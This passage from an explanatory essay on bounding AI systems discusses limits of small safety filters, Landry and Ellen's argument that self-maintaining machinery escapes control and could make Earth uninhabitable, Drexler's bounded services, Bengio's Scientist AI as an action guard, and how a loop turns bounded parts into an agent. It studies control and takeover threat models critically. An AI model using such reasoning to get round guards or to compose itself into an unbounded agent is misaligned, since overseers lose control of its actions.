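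The proof concerns models that will solve the puzzle and obey what they find, and it doesn't show how often users could exploit real models this way. Ordinary errors probably matter more for present products, since the guards discussed earlier missed most unfamiliar kinds of failure even when no one used cryptography against them. The theoretical result matters more for the long term, because it gives a reason to doubt that better training will ever make a small filter sufficient for a much stronger model.

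This limit doesn't apply to the hospital's dose rule, because the rule checks the displayed number and not the wording of the question. But the rule can't stop the nurse from doing arithmetic on paper afterwards.

### Landry and Ellen on machinery that maintains itself

Forrest Landry, an independent researcher, and Remmelt Ellen, who called for design scopes in the first place, make a much stronger claim. They argue that fully autonomous machinery which learns and maintains itself would eventually make the world uninhabitable for humans, whatever its designers intended. Their argument, in outline, is this:

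1. Machinery that reprograms and reproduces its own parts keeps changing, and so do its effects on its surroundings. *Assumed*, as a description of the machinery in question.
2. Changes accumulate if their physical effects help the machinery to persist or spread, whether or not anyone intended them. *Argued*, by analogy with evolution.
3. A control system has to detect, model, evaluate and correct harmful effects, but the range of possible effects grows faster than its capacity to do this. *Argued.*
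4. The conditions that favour such machinery differ from those that humans need to live. *Argued.*
5. So its effects will converge on conditions that are lethal to humans, and no control system can prevent this. *Argued.*

Whether a scope can hold depends largely on whether control falls behind as systems grow. Ten components can form 45 pairs, while a hundred can form 4,950, so possible interactions multiply faster than parts. But a controller doesn't always have to follow each interaction. A water heater's thermostat can keep the water at the right temperature by measuring one number, without tracking the molecules, because the differences between them average out.

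Landry developed a simple "hashiness" model to show when such shortcuts fail, over five conversations with Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for his work on the long-term future. The model is named after *hash functions*, which scramble data so thoroughly that changing one letter of the input changes the output unpredictably. Sandberg describes it using functions that operate on strings of 0s and 1s, with one function representing the AI and another representing the system meant to control it. The functions vary in complexity and in hashiness, which is how much they mix information. The question is when the controller can still find a way to keep the AI's output within the desired set.

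At one extreme, the controller can adjust the AI in small steps, like turning a thermostat dial. At the other, every adjustment scrambles the result, so the controller can only guess. An ideal hash function behaves this way. Getting one particular output of 20 binary digits would take about a million attempts, and 40 digits would take about a trillion. If advanced AI and its effects resembled a hash function, control would soon require too many attempts to be practical.

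Where real systems lie between these extremes is an empirical question. Developers have a strong incentive to avoid hashiness, because people would not pay for an assistant whose answers changed unpredictably with small changes to the prompt. Landry and Ellen's concern is more plausible for the effects of millions of assistants on an economy or an ecosystem, which may be much harder to predict.

*Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, the description the project used to recruit members in late 2024, acknowledged that nobody had proved uncontainability in mathematical notation from empirically sound premises. Landry had set out his reasoning in computer programs and his own analytical language, which the description acknowledged were not accessible to other researchers. Sandberg needed eight hours of conversation to understand the model. The project has received $305,000 in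 grants, according to AI Safety Camp's fundraising page.

The team finished its time at the camp in April 2025 with what it called a first, exploratory step. It was still asking whether the resources needed for control grow steadily, exponentially or in sudden jumps, and its argument depends on a particular answer. The team also planned a second stage, to show that the uncontrolled effects would converge on human extinction. Even a complete proof that control has limits would not show this, because an uncontrolled process is not necessarily lethal.

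Some critics reply that error correction could prevent the drift. If a machine keeps three copies of its code, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of an error at a given position, and goes by the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong there falls to about three in a million. With five copies, it falls to about one in 100 million. Reliability improves far faster than the number of copies grows, at least when the errors are independent.

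In *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an online discussion of Landry's reasoning, a defender answers that people who propose error correction tend to misunderstand what it involves in practice. The defender has a point. Error correction can restore code to its reference version, but it can't reveal whether that version is slowly harming the environment. It also doesn't help with changes the machinery makes deliberately because they improve its performance. However, the objection shows that random copying errors alone needn't cause drift. Landry and Ellen therefore have to rely on deliberate or learned changes, which an intelligent system or its overseers might also be able to assess.

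The argument also lacks a timescale. Evolution needs variation, reproduction and selection, and Landry and Ellen would have to show how quickly these operate on machinery that may act to prevent them. A drift that took ten years would justify stopping now, but one that took a million years would leave time to find a remedy. Some readers have also complained that Landry uses words such as "proof" and "entropy" in unusual senses. Ellen says he has never claimed to have a mathematical proof. The project asks newcomers not to look for flaws until they understand the model, which is reasonable advice but has probably meant that fewer people have tested it.

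Even if the argument is right, it concerns machinery that maintains and reproduces itself without people, so it gives no reason to think that a fixed model on a hospital computer will drift. In practice, it supports a specification that forbids the system from changing its own code, copying itself, or controlling the supply of its own parts. Many people who reject the argument would accept these limits anyway.

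### Bounded services

Some researchers want to get the benefits of advanced AI from systems that stay within such limits. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) objects that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a single mind pursuing goals in the world, and proposes *comprehensive AI services* instead. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited resources and time. Together the services could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services.

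This approach separates improving a service from using it. For example, a document translator doesn't rewrite itself. Developers use other services to design a better translator, test it and release it as a new product, which gives people a chance to inspect the change. The halting problem is also less of an obstacle, because a service stops when it exceeds its time limit.

Each service would need a scope much like the ward assistant's, with a stated task, inputs, permissions and a limit on time and computing. The scope would also need to state where the service's output may go. A service that designs molecules is much safer if a chemist reads its designs than if a laboratory robot makes the molecules automatically. Services that develop other services would need the strictest scopes, since a flaw in one could spread to every product it helps to build.

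Drexler wrote before language models became widely used. Developers have since built the kind of system he hoped they could do without, including agents such as GPT-6 Astra that work on long tasks across many subjects. This weakens any hope that developers would choose services without being required to, though it doesn't refute his claim that services would be sufficient.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a *Scientist AI* in a February 2025 paper. It would try to understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, with a probability for each. Another would use those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. The paper is a research plan and doesn't report a working system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

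A Scientist AI asked about a dose might estimate a 2 per cent chance that 155 milligrams will harm the patient, but it wouldn't recommend anything. It would reach that estimate by weighing the theory that her kidneys are stable against the theory that they are failing. Considering several explanations should make it less confident when there is little evidence, whereas a language model that settles on one explanation can be confidently wrong.

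Bengio's team also wants to use the Scientist AI as a guard for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. This partly answers the argument about weak filters, since the guard could be as capable as the agent. But the estimate is only as good as the theories behind it, so the problem of modelling the ward remains unsolved.

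The scope of a Scientist AI would have to exclude tools, goals and any memory that lets it pursue a plan from one question to the next. It would also have to exclude questions that call for a plan, such as "Which sequence of messages would persuade the board to approve the drug?", even if the answer is given as probabilities, while allowing questions that call for a prediction, such as "What will happen if we give this drug?" As with the permitted lists discussed earlier, someone or something has to distinguish these two kinds of question.

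### Assembling an agent from bounded parts

Users can use a short program to turn a system that only answers questions into one that acts. The program prompts the system for the next step, carries it out, returns the result and repeats. The question-answering system doesn't change, and each answer may be within its scope, but the combination pursues a goal for as long as the program runs. Developers already build agents from language models in much this way. The harness that Franco and Gershenson describe is such a loop. They also conclude that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group.

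This can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose the hospital installs a drug cabinet that prepares whatever dose a nurse enters, and a technician connects it to the ward assistant to save the nurses some typing. The assistant still only displays doses and the cabinet still only prepares what it receives, but together they can prepare a drug that nobody has checked, which neither product's scope allowed for. People have good reasons to make such connections, because an agent that finishes a job saves more work than an adviser that describes it.

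Supporters of bounded systems can reply that whoever connects the parts has made a new product and should write a new specification for it. This is a good rule for a hospital, which can identify the technician, forbid other software from reading the assistant's screen, and make the cabinet wait for a nurse's confirmation. The dose-checking program also remains useful in the combined system, as long as every dose still has to pass through it.

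The rule is much harder to apply to a public online service. The provider can limit how quickly a customer asks questions, check the identity of anyone who connects software to the service, and look for patterns that suggest a loop. But it can't see what the customer does with the answers, or which other companies' services supply the missing parts. If a developer lets people download the model, it loses even those checks, because anyone can add the loop on their own computer.
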